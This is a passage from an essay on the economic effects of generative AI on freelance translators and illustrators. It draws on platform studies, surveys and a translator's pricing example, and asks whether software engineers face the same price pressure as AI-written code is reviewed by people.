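Freelance platforms record jobs and payments, so researchers can check these reports against the records. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) used data from Upwork, one of the largest platforms, to compare freelancers in occupations that AI affects heavily with those in less affected ones, before and after the release of ChatGPT and of image generators such as Midjourney. They report in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that freelancers in the heavily affected occupations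 had 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less. Experienced freelancers did worse than others.

The 5% fall is a change in average earnings, while the 43% is the share of translators who reported lower income, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If 43% of a group each lost 12% of their earnings and nobody else's changed, the group's average would fall by about 5%.

Narrower categories of jobs show larger losses. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted job postings from a leading platform into 116 kinds of skill. Demand for skills that ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below its earlier trend, with the steepest decline in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand grew for skills that AI complemented or did not affect. For freelance developers who could build with AI, demand for machine-learning programming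 rose by 24%, and demand for chatbot development nearly tripled.

Job postings don't measure earnings, and a client who leaves the platform for an agency looks the same in these data as one who switches to ChatGPT. Both studies also predate the agents of 2026. Still, they show a loss that productivity surveys could not find, because when a client uses AI instead of posting a job, no freelancer works on that job and can be surveyed about it.

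### Why the reports differ from engineers'

A salaried engineer who finishes early earns the same that month, but a translator's client can ask for a lower price. 翻訳個人事業主の仕事's *AIを使って安く大量に訳す。それが翻訳者の生き残る道なのでしょうか？* (2026), a blog post by a Japanese freelance translator, works through an example in which AI lets a translator handle 5,000 words a day instead of 2,500 and the rate falls by 30%. Income rises by 40%, but only if there is enough work to fill the day. If the translator still gets only 2,500 words, income falls by 30%, though the work takes half the time. The translator needs about 3,570 words a day to break even. Rivals can buy the same tools, so the rate may fall further, and if it halves, twice the work earns no more than before.

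Agencies don't seem to be keeping much of the gain either. Their gross margin on translation stayed at 38% in ELIS Research's survey, which suggests that most of the saving went to clients. Salaried translators are at risk too. Bowker and Rodrigues report that the Canadian government's Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, plans to cut a quarter of its staff by 2030. But freelancers' incomes don't always fall. Swiss translators charged direct clients about 90 francs an hour for post-editing, the same as for revising a human translation, and 60% of the Swiss sample were satisfied with their income.

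People want far more translation now that it is nearly free. Google Translate alone handles about a trillion words a month, according to Colliander's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (2026). Translators are paid for hardly any of that growth. At Belgian rates, clients would have to order 1.67 times as many words to spend as much on post-editing as they used to spend on translation. Employers, meanwhile, often want software they can't yet afford, which could keep engineers busy as code gets cheaper.

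This explanation fits the chatbot developers on freelance platforms well, but not the new applications that Demirer and colleagues counted, because total use didn't rise with the number of applications. Engineers may be benefiting from a backlog that will eventually run out.

Undetected errors can do more harm in some kinds of translation than in others. Anna's company concentrates on medical work, where a mistake can hurt someone. Its yearly income fell by half during the pandemic and has recovered to between 600,000 and 700,000 yuan, close to its earlier level. A clumsy sentence in a romance novel does little harm, and the French division of the romance publisher Harlequin stopped using many of its translators in January 2026, according to Publishers Weekly's *PEN America Finds Literary Translators Underpaid, Underappreciated*.

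Anna is an imperfect example, however, because much of her high-end work is live interpreting for direct clients, who may be paying for her presence and discretion as well as her accuracy. Law and medicine were also the most common specialisms among the Belgian freelancers, half of whom were unhappy with their income. Translators benefit from working in fields where errors are dangerous only if clients consider that danger when choosing whom to pay.

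Clients often order a translation because they can't read one of the languages, so they can judge whether it reads smoothly but not whether it is accurate. Colliander quotes experts who warn that the more natural AI text sounds, the harder it is to find the errors that matter. A software company has tests, reviewers and customer complaints, so it has more ways to notice that an engineer's judgement was worth paying for.

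Illustrators don't fit this explanation well. An art director can see at once whether a picture is good, yet more than a third of illustrators reported lower income. Buyers who can judge quality can also tell when the AI's version is good enough to do without the illustrator, while buyers who can't have some reason to keep an expert. The ability to judge could therefore raise or lower fees, so it explains little on its own.

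Agencies hand translators a machine draft, while the engineers whom Huang and colleagues watched chose their own agents and tasks. This probably explains some of the difference in enjoyment. It does little to explain the difference in income, since 37% of translators in the Society of Authors survey had used generative AI and only 8% had done so because a publisher or client asked. The Japanese translator willingly uses AI for research and for comparing possible wordings, but still expects a price war. Many engineers use AI under pressure from managers and keep their full salaries.

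The first two of the five explanations account for more of the gap in pay than the others do. But not every translator is earning less. In a forum thread titled *In 2026 so far, my overall income from language services is* (2026), a Belgian who translates from French into Dutch reported earning slightly more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The first person to reply wrote "about the same", meaning as bad as last year.

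### Is code review the next post-editing?

The comparison with software engineering rests on similar steps in both fields. A machine produces a cheap first draft, and a person who used to write starts correcting. The buyer then pays a fraction of the writing rate for correction, although checking a machine's work can take longer than expected. Girletti's earlier research found that correcting a machine translation takes more time than revising a human one, and AI-written pull requests also took longer to get through review at the company that He and colleagues studied. Buyers in both fields may then drop the human check. Chinese firms already deliver nearly 30% of translation tasks without one, and people were reviewing a shrinking share of pull requests at that company. If this continues, engineers' present enthusiasm could resemble the early months in the Japanese translator's example,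 before rivals catch up and the price falls.

The best argument against it is that a translator starts with a finished text, while an engineer usually starts with an unclear request. The original manual already contains everything the translation needs to include. At the online shop, somebody has to decide how the saved basket should work before an agent can build it, and somebody has to maintain the feature for years afterwards. An engineer can also run the result to see whether it works. Some translators are trying to move into similar work. The Japanese translator suggests helping foreign companies communicate in the Japanese market and charging by the project, instead of selling English-to-Japanese translation by the word. That is close to what engineers mean by "product engineer".

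The comparison therefore fits some engineers much better than others. Contractors who receive a complete specification, charge by the job and never speak to the software's users are in nearly the same position as agency translators. Their clients are likely to ask for a discount because an AI agent wrote the first draft. Engineers who help decide what to build have more protection, for as long as employers want a person to make those decisions.
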